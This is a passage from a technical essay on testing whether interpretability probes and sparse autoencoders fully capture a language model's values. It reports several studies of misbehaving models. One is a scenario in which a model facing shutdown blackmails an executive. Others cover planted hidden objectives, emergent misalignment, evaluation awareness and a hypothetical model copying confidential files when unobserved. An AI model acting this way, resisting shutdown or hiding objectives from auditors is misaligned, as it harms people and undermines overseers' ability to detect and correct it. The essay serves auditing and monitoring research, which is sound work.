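The usual solution is to subtract the mean across all the concepts, which brought the average cosine in the mathematical study to 0.00. But the resulting vectors add up to zero, so each one is exactly minus the sum of the others, and the held-out test always gives an r of 0. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues have this property, so any one of the 171 lies in the span of the other 170, whatever it represents. Leaving out a whole family doesn't avoid the problem, because the family's average still lies in the span of the remaining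 vectors. The researcher has to recompute the mean from the remaining concepts and subtract it from every vector, including any held out.

The other correction by Sofroniew and colleagues was to remove the main axes along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. This reduced some of the fluctuation in readings between tokens, though their main findings were the same without it. It is a useful second step for values because neutral text shows how activations vary when the concepts of interest are mostly absent.

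Some of what vectors share does not come from the template. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made all its personality directions orthogonal, steering became much weaker, probably because related traits have something in common. It settled on separating only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The shared part can also be a value-relevant direction, like the compliance direction that Han and colleagues found by comparing two ways of extracting the same values. A researcher who removes a shared component should therefore also probe it separately.

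To find out how much of the apparent coverage comes from the template, the researcher can extract the held-out concepts with a different one. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted the trait "evil" from OLMo-3-7B using descriptions of a character, dialogues and stories. All three gave directions that made the model's text more evil, by an average of about 10 to 13 points out of 100, but they brought out different aspects of the trait. Directions extracted with the same template share a component, so the researcher should subtract a separate mean for each template before comparing them. If a held-out concept is 10 percent outside the span with the original template and 60 percent outside with a new one, much of the apparent coverage depended on the template.

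## Measuring how much of the model's behaviour the probes account for

The role vectors of Lu and colleagues accounted for a fifth to a third of the variance in ordinary chat activations. The remaining variance matters only if the model would make different choices without it, in which case leaving even 1 percent unexplained may be too much.

### Weighting directions by their effect

Variance weights all directions equally, but a model's later layers respond far more strongly to some than to others. In a hypothetical model, activations vary independently along a probed direction p, with variance 99, and an unprobed direction u, with variance 1. The model must choose between telling the truth and softening it, and the log-odds of telling the truth (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of softening) are 0.1p + 2u.

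The probed direction holds 99 percent of the variance in the activations. But it contributes only 0.1² × 99 = 0.99 to the variance of the log-odds of the choice, while the unprobed direction contributes 2² × 1 = 4. The probes therefore account for about 20 percent of that variance.

For a real model, let g be the gradient of the log-odds, meaning how much they rise per unit of movement along each coordinate of the activation. A small change δ shifts the log-odds by g·δ. If the probed part and the remainder vary independently, the effect-weighted share of the probed span is

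mean of (g·P(h − μ))² ÷ mean of (g·(h − μ))²

Here P again projects onto the span and μ is the average activation. The gradient must be recomputed for each choice and describes only small changes, so this share is a rough guide. Three results from 2026 suggest how much it could differ from the share of variance.

### Directions that seem to do nothing

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can shift a model's activations along most dimensions of activation space without a visible effect. To a first approximation, steering along v changes the model's output by Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If Jv₀ is zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

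Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and added random directions at right angles to each steering vector. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting texts for the steered trait. On average, the added directions changed the scores by only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They estimate that about 94 percent of the dimensions in Llama and 86 to 88 percent in Qwen are inert.

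These percentages are weak evidence. To get them, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, but they did not check whether changing activations along those directions affects the output. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have counted as inert regardless of their effect on the output. The percentages also don't match the counts. In one layer of Llama they found 57 active dimensions, which would leave 98.6 percent of 4,096 inert. The reported 94.3 percent would be correct if there were 1,000 dimensions.

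The added directions did affect the output. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added one as long as the steering vector, the model's next-token scores moved 54 to 105 percent as far as they had under the steering vector. A classifier that scored only one trait did not detect the change. A researcher who tests directions only for their effect on politeness might therefore dismiss one that affects something else.

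### Small directions with large effects

The other two results concern the output map, the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The map amplifies some directions much more than others. Moving the activation along a strongly amplified direction changes the scores of different tokens by widely different amounts.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) measured where 27 concepts lie in this ordering, across 17 models. They sorted the directions from largest to smallest spread and added up each concept vector's squared length along them until they reached half its total. The directions needed to reach half held 92.6 percent of the total spread for concept vectors, compared with 75.8 percent for random vectors, so concepts tend to lie in directions with less spread. The gap almost vanished in two small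 Llama models and reversed in one other. The concepts were simple ones, such as verb tenses and the relation between a country and its capital, and Acharya and colleagues leave open whether honesty would behave the same way.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5 percent of directions that the output map amplifies least in each of ten models and replaced the activation's component in them with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in eight random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Replacing the least-amplified component moved the token scores less than the random changes did, but it changed the model's most likely next token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

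This can happen because a prediction depends mostly on the few tokens that are already likely. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the score of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 shifts the odds between them by about 22 percent. The same change to two tokens the model would never write moves the scores just as far but makes no practical difference. Moving along the quietest directions barely changes the scores of most tokens, but it does change the scores of the most likely ones relative to each other.

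Xu studied only the final activation and the choice of the next token, so the result may not hold in the middle layers, where researchers usually probe for values. But a choice between two actions also depends on a difference between the options, so a small change can decide it when they are close. The tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total, while the typical document showed almost none.

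A small part of the remainder may determine what the model does, even if much of it is harmless. Researchers can't identify that part from the remainder's size or variance. They can instead measure how well the probe readings account for the model's choices.

### The completeness score

Selecting concepts that each relate to a decision doesn't guarantee that together they explain it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score for this, mainly with image classifiers in mind. If a set of concepts is complete, the readings for those concepts should contain everything the network needs to reach its decision. The score is

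completeness = (accuracy from the concept readings − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − chance)

To compute the first accuracy, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network, the decoder, to turn the readings back into an activation. They passed this activation through the original model's remaining layers, which stayed fixed, and checked how often the output was right. This keeps the test close to the model under study, because its own layers still produce the output.

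Suppose a model chooses correctly 92 percent of the time, chance is 50 percent, and the probe readings alone reach 80 percent accuracy. The completeness score is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.92 − 0.50) = 0.71. For the model with hidden favouritism towards its developer, where guessing on 60 of 100 choices gave a raw accuracy of 70 percent, the score is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This equals the behavioural coverage, the share of choices that needed no guessing, so the score corrects for lucky guesses.

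A set can be missing only one item and still score zero. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of several independent coin flips, which is 1 if an odd number of them are heads. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so completeness is 0 until the last flip is added, which raises it to 1.

Values can combine in the same way. A model might endorse praise of its developer and criticism of rivals, but reject criticism of its developer and praise of rivals. If all four cases are equally common, a probe for praise predicts nothing about what the model endorses, and neither does a probe for whether the text is about the developer, but the two together predict every choice. A researcher who added probes one at a time and kept only those that raised the score would discard both.

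The example also shows why the decoder needs some flexibility. A rule that adds up weighted readings and applies a threshold can get at most three of the four cases right. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), recommends optimising over a flexible class of decoders, and adding concepts if the score is still too low.

### How a decoder can inflate the score

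A flexible decoder can also succeed for the wrong reason. Under superposition, unprobed features affect the probe readings. In the plane with three features, a decoder trained on examples of flattery could identify flattery perfectly from the honesty and obedience readings, even though the set has no probe for it.

This problem is known as leakage in networks that must make their decisions through a list of named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports experiments in which leakage kept accuracy about as high with an incomplete set of concepts as with a complete one. Accuracy with the incomplete set dropped only under stronger pressure on the concept scores to match their labels, so high accuracy did not show that the set was complete.

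A partial check is to change a reading by hand and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. If the decoder uses the honesty reading as a measure of honesty, raising it should make the decoder predict an honest choice with higher probability. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports this kind of check on networks that classify birds. Correcting the concept scores helped all of the leaky networks when they had a complete list of 112 concepts, though it helped some only slightly, and it no longer helped some of them when the list was incomplete. A decoder that predicts well but responds badly to corrections is therefore a reason to suspect that concepts are missing.

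The researcher can also round each reading to a few levels, such as low, medium and high, which removes most of the faint traces the decoder could exploit. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that when there is only one reading and it takes two values, the best accuracy can be calculated directly from how often the model makes each choice at each value, so no decoder needs training. If the score falls sharply after rounding, much of the original score may have come from leakage, although rounding also discards real differences of degree.

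Even a simple decoder's accuracy can be overestimated. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to predict from a model's activations which of two replies people preferred. In the first version of the paper, a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5 percent of the time and a small non-linear network 95.2 percent. The standard diagnostics had not detected an overestimate, but when Kirin measured the same readouts again on the same model and data with added controls, the figures fell to about 61 and 65 percent.

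### A test on choices between options

The completeness score needs two changes to work for values. First, a question such as whether to soften bad news has no correct label, so the researcher predicts the model's own choice. Second, models often answer differently when asked again, so the researcher replaces the full accuracy with the best accuracy any predictor could achieve, which is how often the model's most common answer to a question matches its answer on a new run.

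The test then goes as follows:

1. Write pairs of options that set values against each other, present each pair in both orders, and record the model's choice over several runs.
2. Store the activations while the model processes each option, before it starts to answer. Just before the answer, an activation may already contain the decision ("A" or "B"), which a decoder could read without knowing anything about values.
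3. Predict the choices from the probe readings, on topics that the decoder has not encountered.
4. Predict them again from the readings together with the remainder, h − Ph, using the same type of decoder.
5. Take the gain from the remainder as the gap in the probe set.

Suppose chance accuracy is 50 percent, the readings reach 80, adding the remainder raises accuracy to 88, and the ceiling is 92. Completeness is then 0.71 for the readings and 0.90 for both together. The difference of 0.19 comes from information in the layer that helps to predict the choice and that the probes don't capture. The information behind the remaining 0.10 may be in another layer or in a form the decoder can't use.

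Chance accuracy depends on how often the model picks each option. If a model picks the harmless option in 90 percent of the pairs, always guessing "harmless" is right 90 percent of the time. With a ceiling of 98 percent, readings that reach 92 percent have a completeness of (0.92 − 0.90)/(0.98 − 0.90) = 0.25. Using 50 percent as chance would give 0.88.

The remainder has thousands of dimensions, so a decoder can easily find accidental patterns in it. To measure how much of the gain is accidental, the researcher can shuffle the remainders between examples and repeat step 4. A gain can also come from the subject of the text, which may predict a choice without being what the model responds to. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by comparing their preference probe with their text-encoder probe. The preference probe predicted utilities better, and its lead grew on topics absent from its training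 tasks.

The preference probe can also serve as a benchmark, because it was fitted to the full activation and to the model's own choices. Its correlation with the utilities of unseen tasks was 0.87, so it predicted about 75 percent of the variance. (On new topics, the correlation was 0.83.) If a set of named value probes predicted 50 percent of the variance on the same tasks, it would capture about two thirds of what a linear probe can predict from the full activation.

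However, a linear decoder can miss preferences that exist only in comparisons. Kirin points out that applying a linear probe to the difference between two options is the same as scoring each option separately and subtracting. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of separate scores can reproduce its choices. The researcher then needs a decoder that takes both options together.

### Keeping, deleting and swapping the probed span

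The causal version of the test changes activations during a run to check whether the model uses the probed span, which prediction alone can't show. The researcher can replace h with h − P(h − μ), which deletes what the probes detect by setting the probed part to its average, or with μ + P(h − μ), which keeps only that part. If the set is sufficient, the model's choices should stay the same after the second change. If they also stay the same after the first, the model can make them without the probed span, perhaps because it stores the same information elsewhere. Gilg and colleagues found several orthogonal directions that all tracked preferences, so deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the preference.

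Both results need to be compared with those from other subspaces of the same size. Even the random changes in Xu's experiment altered the most likely token in up to 29 percent of documents, so a few altered choices after deleting the probed span would prove little. As with variance, the fairer comparison is with subspaces built from differences between random groups of texts.

Keeping only the probed part of the activation may make the model produce nonsense even if the probes cover all its values, because forty directions out of 4,096 probably can't carry the grammar and content of a sentence. A gentler test is to run the model on two similar situations in which it chooses differently, then copy the probed part of the activation from one run, the donor, into the other.

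Suppose the log-odds of reporting a fraud are +2 in one situation and −2 in the donor situation. Copying the donor's probed part lowers the +2 to −1, which closes 75 percent of the gap. If copying a random subspace of the same size closes 10 percent, the probed span accounts for about 65 percentage points more than chance. The researcher then copies only the remainder, the part outside the probed span. If that also moves the log-odds substantially, something outside the span also affects the choice.

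Xu used this design for the quietest 5 percent of directions, with donors whose most likely token was the second most likely token for the other document. In nine of the ten models, the median swap closed between 15 and 54 percent of the gap beyond what random swaps did. For values, the two situations should differ as little as possible apart from the value, since otherwise the swap may also transfer the topic.

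Swapping can also reveal a value that scores zero on completeness. In the model that favours its developer, the praise reading alone doesn't predict the model's choice, but swapping praise for criticism in a text about the developer reverses that choice. The effects of swapping the two parts may not add up to 100 percent, because later layers can combine them. A swap may also create an activation that no real text would produce, so the result is most convincing when the prediction test gives the same result.

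### The emotion vectors as a test case

The closest real case is Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful and engaging to aversive and unsafe. They asked the model to choose between every pair of activities in both orders, a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons, and computed an Elo rating for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

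They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the readings of all 171 emotion probes on the words that described it. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Picking the best of 171 probes doesn't explain correlations this strong, because with 64 activities the best of 171 unrelated readings would rarely have a correlation stronger than 0.45.

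For the causal test, they split the activities into two halves and steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, on the words describing one half. The vectors whose readings correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it the most, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures across the 35 vectors. This is good evidence that the vectors, or something closely aligned with them, influence what the model says it prefers.

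The correlations don't show that the 171 vectors are sufficient. A correlation of −0.74 means that the "hostile" reading predicts 55 percent of the variance in the ratings, leaving 45 percent unexplained. How much of the remainder the "blissful" reading could predict depends on how strongly the two readings correlate with each other. If their correlation is −0.9, the pair predicts 56 percent of the total variance. If it is −0.3, the pair predicts 81 percent. Since the main axis of the emotion vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, many of the strong predictors may repeat the same information.

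Using all 171 readings at once wouldn't settle the question either, because with more readings than activities, a weighted sum can match all 64 ratings exactly, even if the directions are random. The 4,032 comparisons don't solve this, because they involve the same 64 activities, and a decoder tested on new pairs would already have learned how the model rates each activity. A proper test would need many more activities and would hold some out, preferably whole categories. It would also compare the readings with the full activation, to find out how much of the missing 45 percent the layer contains.

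Steering can't show whether the probes miss value-relevant directions, because it tests only the directions a researcher already has. Sofroniew and colleagues say they can't rule out having missed representations specific to the assistant.

### A score covers only the choices tested

Their other experiments show how much the answer depends on the choice. In one scenario, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and that it could blackmail the executive responsible. Steering towards "desperate" made it blackmail the executive 72 percent of the time, while steering towards "calm" reduced this to zero. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the pleasantness of an emotion doesn't explain this decision, although it tracks the model's preferences between activities well. Keeping only the best predictors of the 64 ratings might therefore have meant dropping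 the probes that matter most for blackmail.

A probe that works well in one setting can fail completely in another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes to predict whether a test model was about to write a particular marker. One of them had an AUC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but was below chance on ordinary chats. The best of the ten had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. A researcher who tested the probes only on the reasoning problems would have picked the wrong one and greatly overestimated how well it predicts the marker elsewhere.

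The same can happen when the model takes on a different persona. The probe that Gilg and colleagues fitted to the ordinary assistant had a correlation of only 0.24 with the preferences of an evil persona set up by a prompt. Probes showed essentially no transfer in either direction between the ordinary assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be a sadist. A score measured on the ordinary assistant may therefore not hold for a model whose training has gone wrong, the case where a researcher would most want to rely on it.

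Rare situations are the hardest to cover. Suppose an unprobed value decides one choice in 10,000, such as whether to copy confidential files when nobody is watching. A random sample of 5,000 choices has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one such case. If it contains one and the probes predict that choice wrongly, their accuracy drops by 0.02 percentage points, far less than the measurement noise. Researchers therefore have to write high-stakes situations deliberately and report the probes' accuracy on them separately from their accuracy on everyday choices. They can do this only for situations they have thought of, and a model may behave differently if it detects that a situation is an artificial test.

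## Searching what is left over for unlisted directions

When adding the remainder improves the prediction of a model's choices, the probe set is missing something relevant to those choices. The size of the improvement doesn't show what is missing, though, and nobody can fit a probe to a concept they haven't thought of. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates because they split activations into features without labels.

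### How a dictionary comes to include an unlisted concept

A sparse autoencoder contains a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. For each activation x, an encoder computes how strongly each direction, or entry, is present:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

The ReLU keeps every strength f_i at zero or above. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions at these strengths, x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Training adjusts the directions, the weights w_i and the offsets b_i and c to minimise the average of

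‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest entries.

In the earlier example, honesty, obedience and flattery lay in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose a dictionary has entries for honesty and obedience only. The activation for a purely flattering text has an overlap of −0.5 with each entry, so giving either one a positive strength would increase the error. Both entries stay at zero, and the text adds 1 to the loss. With λ = 0.1, a third entry along the flattery direction would cut this to about 0.1, so training pushes a spare entry towards flattery even though flattery has no label. But if only one text in a thousand contains flattery, the average loss falls by only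 0.0009, and training will use the entry for a more common pattern if that reduces the loss further.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. The team found entries for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, and steering along them changed the model's output as their descriptions suggested. They warned against reading much into the existence of such entries, since a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie.

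### Searching the remainder

To look for what a probe set has missed, a researcher can take four steps:

1. Subtract the probed span from each activation, which leaves r = (h − μ) − P(h − μ).
2. Train a dictionary on r.
3. Rank its entries by their effect on value-relevant choices.
4. Name the top entries and test the names.

The first step stops the dictionary from using its entries on concepts that already have probes, but it can also remove the unlisted directions the researcher is looking for. The honesty and obedience probes span the whole plane, so subtracting their span removes flattery too. It is therefore worth training another dictionary on the full activations and keeping any entry whose description isn't on the list, even if its direction lies in the probed span.

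The researcher can also subtract a reconstruction built from the named concepts instead of a projection. *Concept-SAE* (2025) models the named concepts first, then trains a second, free module to reconstruct what they leave out. If the strengths of the named concepts can't be negative, honesty and obedience can't be combined to reconstruct pure flattery, so all of it stays in the remainder.

For the third step, a quick estimate of each entry's effect on the log-odds of a choice is f_i × (g·d_i), where g is the gradient of those log-odds. Templeton and colleagues used a version of this estimate to find the entries behind a model's next word. In their case studies, the estimate correlated at 0.8 with the effect of switching each entry off.

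The researcher should rank entries by their effect when active, not by their average effect over all choices. If an entry is active in one choice in 10,000 and moves the log-odds by 5, its average effect is only 0.0005.

If an earlier version of the model is available, researchers can also rank entries by how much they changed. Several studies have done this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave more widely. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) starts with each entry's average change on 44 prompts and then narrows the list in stages, since even its smallest dictionaries have more than 60,000 entries. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the 200 entries that rose or fell furthest were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens. But entries for jailbreaks, sarcasm,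 manipulation and roleplay rose in every model, and the researchers kept about 30 candidates per model for steering tests.

Steering can narrow such a list further. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) kept the ten entries that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o. Adding them made the model misbehave, and subtracting them made misaligned versions behave better. But comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a value they share.

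### Why a convincing name isn't enough

To name an entry, a researcher usually shows a language model some texts that activate the entry strongly and some that don't, and asks what the first group has in common. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how misleading this can be. Human annotators looked at the sentences with the highest values along individual coordinates of the language model BERT, and found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets. They found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 percent of random sets of sentences.

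Automated scores have a similar weakness. Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on a test of how well the descriptions predict an entry's activity, while dictionaries with some of their weights kept at or near random values scored 0.87. A name should therefore count as a guess until it has predicted the entry's activity on new texts and steering has had the expected effect.

A correctly named dictionary entry can still fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Suppose a model has one direction for deception and another, at right angles to it, for deceiving auditors, and the second is active only when the first is. With an entry for each direction, reconstructing a case of deceiving auditors takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry along their sum needs a strength of only 1.41, so training with a penalty on total strength favours it, and the general deception entry stays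 at zero in exactly those cases. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues report that in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, an entry for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", which had its own entry.

### Better at finding concepts than at using them

A dictionary entry is therefore a poor replacement for a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, in which classifiers built on dictionary entries did no better than those built directly on the activations. In another comparison, on 500 concepts, dictionaries did worse than several simple methods at detecting the concepts, and worse than prompting and fine-tuning at steering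 the model. One reason is that an activation rebuilt from the dictionary contains less information than the original.

In the successes they cite, by contrast, no one had to specify the concept in advance. In one, dictionary entries showed that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented "rabbit" as the final word before it began the second line. In another, researchers used a dictionary to find which features of a response predicted human ratings in data used to train assistants, and discovered that the raters often preferred toxic responses.

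Errors also do less harm in discovery. An unreliable entry makes a bad monitor, but it can still lead a researcher to a new concept. The researcher can then label texts for that concept, check whether it matters, and fit an ordinary probe to add to the probe set, all without using the entry again.

Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts has little reason to put more effort into dictionaries. They also leave open whether better dictionaries will compete on known concepts. Judging a probe set, however, depends on the unknown concepts.

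### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, ran this kind of search with a known answer. They subtracted what the model under study shared with other models, rather than named concepts.

They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They first trained a single dictionary of 65,536 entries, called the atlas, on four of the models together. The atlas turns the four models' activations on a text into one shared set of strengths for its entries, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations from those strengths. To add the fifth model, they froze the atlas and fitted only a linear map, which predicts the fifth model's activations from the strengths the other four produce on the same text. They did this twice, once with Mistral as the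 fifth model and once with Qwen.

The unexplained variance, the share of the activation variance that the rebuilt activations miss, was 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. An atlas also misses a good deal of the variance in the models it was trained on. When each model was one of the four used for training, the unexplained variance was 0.35 for Mistral and 0.53 for Qwen, so leaving them out added only 0.24 and 0.20.

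Wu and Che then used a small amount of extra training to plant three objectives in each held-out model: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected answers to prompts that brought out the objective and to matched prompts that didn't, and subtracted what the atlas could reconstruct. They trained a second dictionary of 4,096 entries on the remainder and ranked its entries by how much more active they were when the prompt brought out the objective.

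The planted objective came out as the top entry for all three objectives in both models, from each of three random starts. In the Mistral versions, they also tried two other methods:

| Method | Average rank of the best entry for the objective | Median activity ratio, objective to control |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary on the model's full activations | 12 | 9.7 |
| Dictionary shared by the model and Llama | 9 | 10.7 |
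| Atlas, then a dictionary on the remainder | 1 | 8.5 |

The last column compares how active the six best entries were on the two groups of answers. By this measure, the entries from the remainder did not separate the groups any better. Wu and Che say these entries ranked higher because the atlas had already absorbed common wording and the habits of assistants, which would otherwise take up places in the dictionary. An auditor who read the top 20 entries would often have found the objective with any of the three methods.

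When Wu and Che subtracted a combination of the top six directions at every step of writing, the rate at which the models expressed the objectives fell from 100 percent to 59, 5 and then 0 as the strength of the subtraction increased from 14 to 16. They caution that such edits can make answers generic, so some of the effect may come from a loss of detail. The control answers still never mentioned the objectives, but they hadn't before the subtraction either.

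The experiment was easier than a real search because Wu and Che knew which prompts would bring out each objective, so they could compare answers with and without it. A researcher who doesn't suspect that a model was trained to promote a dessert would have no reason to compare questions about dessert with questions about something else. The result shows that the method can identify an unlisted objective once a researcher has texts in which it appears.

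### What "outside the panel" means

Wu and Che also used the method on ordinary Qwen, without planting anything. They compared 96 answers on politics with 96 on neutral institutional topics. In the remainder, they found a group of entries for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Steering against these entries reduced Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 percent. On another set, it reduced the share of law-and-order answers from 100 to 42 percent. Answers on unrelated topics such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed.

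Wu and Che describe these entries as outside the panel, the four models used to build the atlas. This means only that a linear map from the atlas didn't reconstruct that part of Qwen's activations, not that the behaviour is harmful or unique to Qwen. The four models all come from Western developers, and an atlas that included a model more closely related to Qwen might have captured the same entries. An entry can also fall outside the panel because the atlas learned it badly, and the atlas leaves much of the variance unexplained even in the panel's own models.

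A trait that the panel models share may also be unsafe. If all four models flatter their users, the atlas will learn flattery, rebuild it in the fifth model and remove it from the remainder. The developers trained these models on similar texts for similar purposes, so the models probably share many faults. A researcher who wants to know what the probes missed therefore also has to read the atlas entries and compare their names with the list of probed concepts.

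### How many concepts have an entry

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the dictionary would have had an entry for the missing value. In their 2024 work, Templeton and colleagues emphasised a different measure, how likely a concept is to be present when its entry is active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post on that work, distinguishes this from how likely an important feature is to have an entry at all.

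Templeton and colleagues made some checks of this second kind. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found entries for only about 60 percent of them in the 34-million-entry dictionary. To look for a borough's entry, they gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active entries and had a person judge whether a description of any of those entries singled out the borough.

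A concept's chance of having an entry depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, that chance passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of active entries. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the entries were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left N at about 12 million. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active entries.

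The rebuilt activation can represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out, for example, that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A researcher who reads the entries one at a time would find two harmless descriptions and miss the combination.

Many of the new entries in a larger dictionary also split up concepts that a smaller one already covers. One entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes earlier work that distinguished entries that add missing information from entries that refine existing ones. The number of entries therefore overstates how many concepts a dictionary has found, and dictionaries trained from different random starts don't find all the same concepts.

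Tests on artificial data, where the true directions are known, suggest that a dictionary can rebuild activations well without finding those directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of 3,200 entries. When some directions were much more common than others, two standard types of dictionary explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. Other types recovered up to 43 percent.

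### Dark matter

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild is often called its dark matter. Some of it consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, which a larger one could add. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the unexplained variance of dictionaries of different sizes. With F entries, it is

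0.186 + 2.708 × F^(−0.317)

This gives 31 percent for 16,000 entries and 22 percent for a million. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this type will get below 18.6 percent, however large it is.

The errors are also partly predictable. A linear map from the activation predicted between 15 and 72 percent of their variance, depending on the dictionary, and large dictionaries mostly did badly on the same texts as small ones. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the errors, the predictable part gave more interpretable entries than the rest and left less variance unexplained (0.54 compared with 0.59). They suspect that the predictable part contains more features still to be learned, so it is the better place to continue a search. But leaving out the other part still worsened the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size.

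Published figures for dark matter are easy to misread, because they are shares of different things. Shi and colleagues collect several:

| Model | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Activation variance left unexplained | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Activation variance left unexplained by an unlimited dictionary, by extrapolation | 18.6% |
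| An 18-layer model | Influence of the input on the output that passes through unexplained parts | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the researchers found the explanation satisfying | About 25% |

These figures cannot be converted into one another, and none is a share of the model's values. Even the same measure can vary greatly within one paper. Wu and Che report an unexplained variance of 0.59 for ordinary Mistral but 0.117 for a version with a planted objective. The small amount of extra training can hardly explain this gap, so the two measurements probably differ in some other way.

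### Curved features that absorb entries

Curvature may be an obstacle as well as frequency. When a concept lies on a curve, as deference did in an earlier example, a dictionary can represent it only with many entries, each a straight direction, placed along the curve. Each additional entry improves the approximation slightly, so training may keep adding entries to a common concept's curve instead of using them for rare features.

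Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocating entries. A feature's share of the loss is its frequency times the loss that remains after it has received n entries. One entry is enough for an ordinary feature, but the loss for a curved one might fall slowly, for example as n^(−0.1). If such a curved feature is active on a tenth of all tokens, its next entry reduces the average loss by about 0.01 × n^(−1.1). The first entry for an ordinary feature that is active once in a million tokens reduces the average loss by about 0.000001. The curved feature would receive about 4,300 entries before the rare one received any. If the rare feature were active once in a billion tokens, the curved one would receive 2.3 million entries first.

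In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common curved feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they trained small dictionaries on artificial curves whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping. If the features of language models are like that, the problem is minor. However, Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B used far more entries on curved concepts than the number of dimensions those concepts occupy, so curved features do use up at least some extra entries in a real model.

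### Rare dispositions and specialised dictionaries

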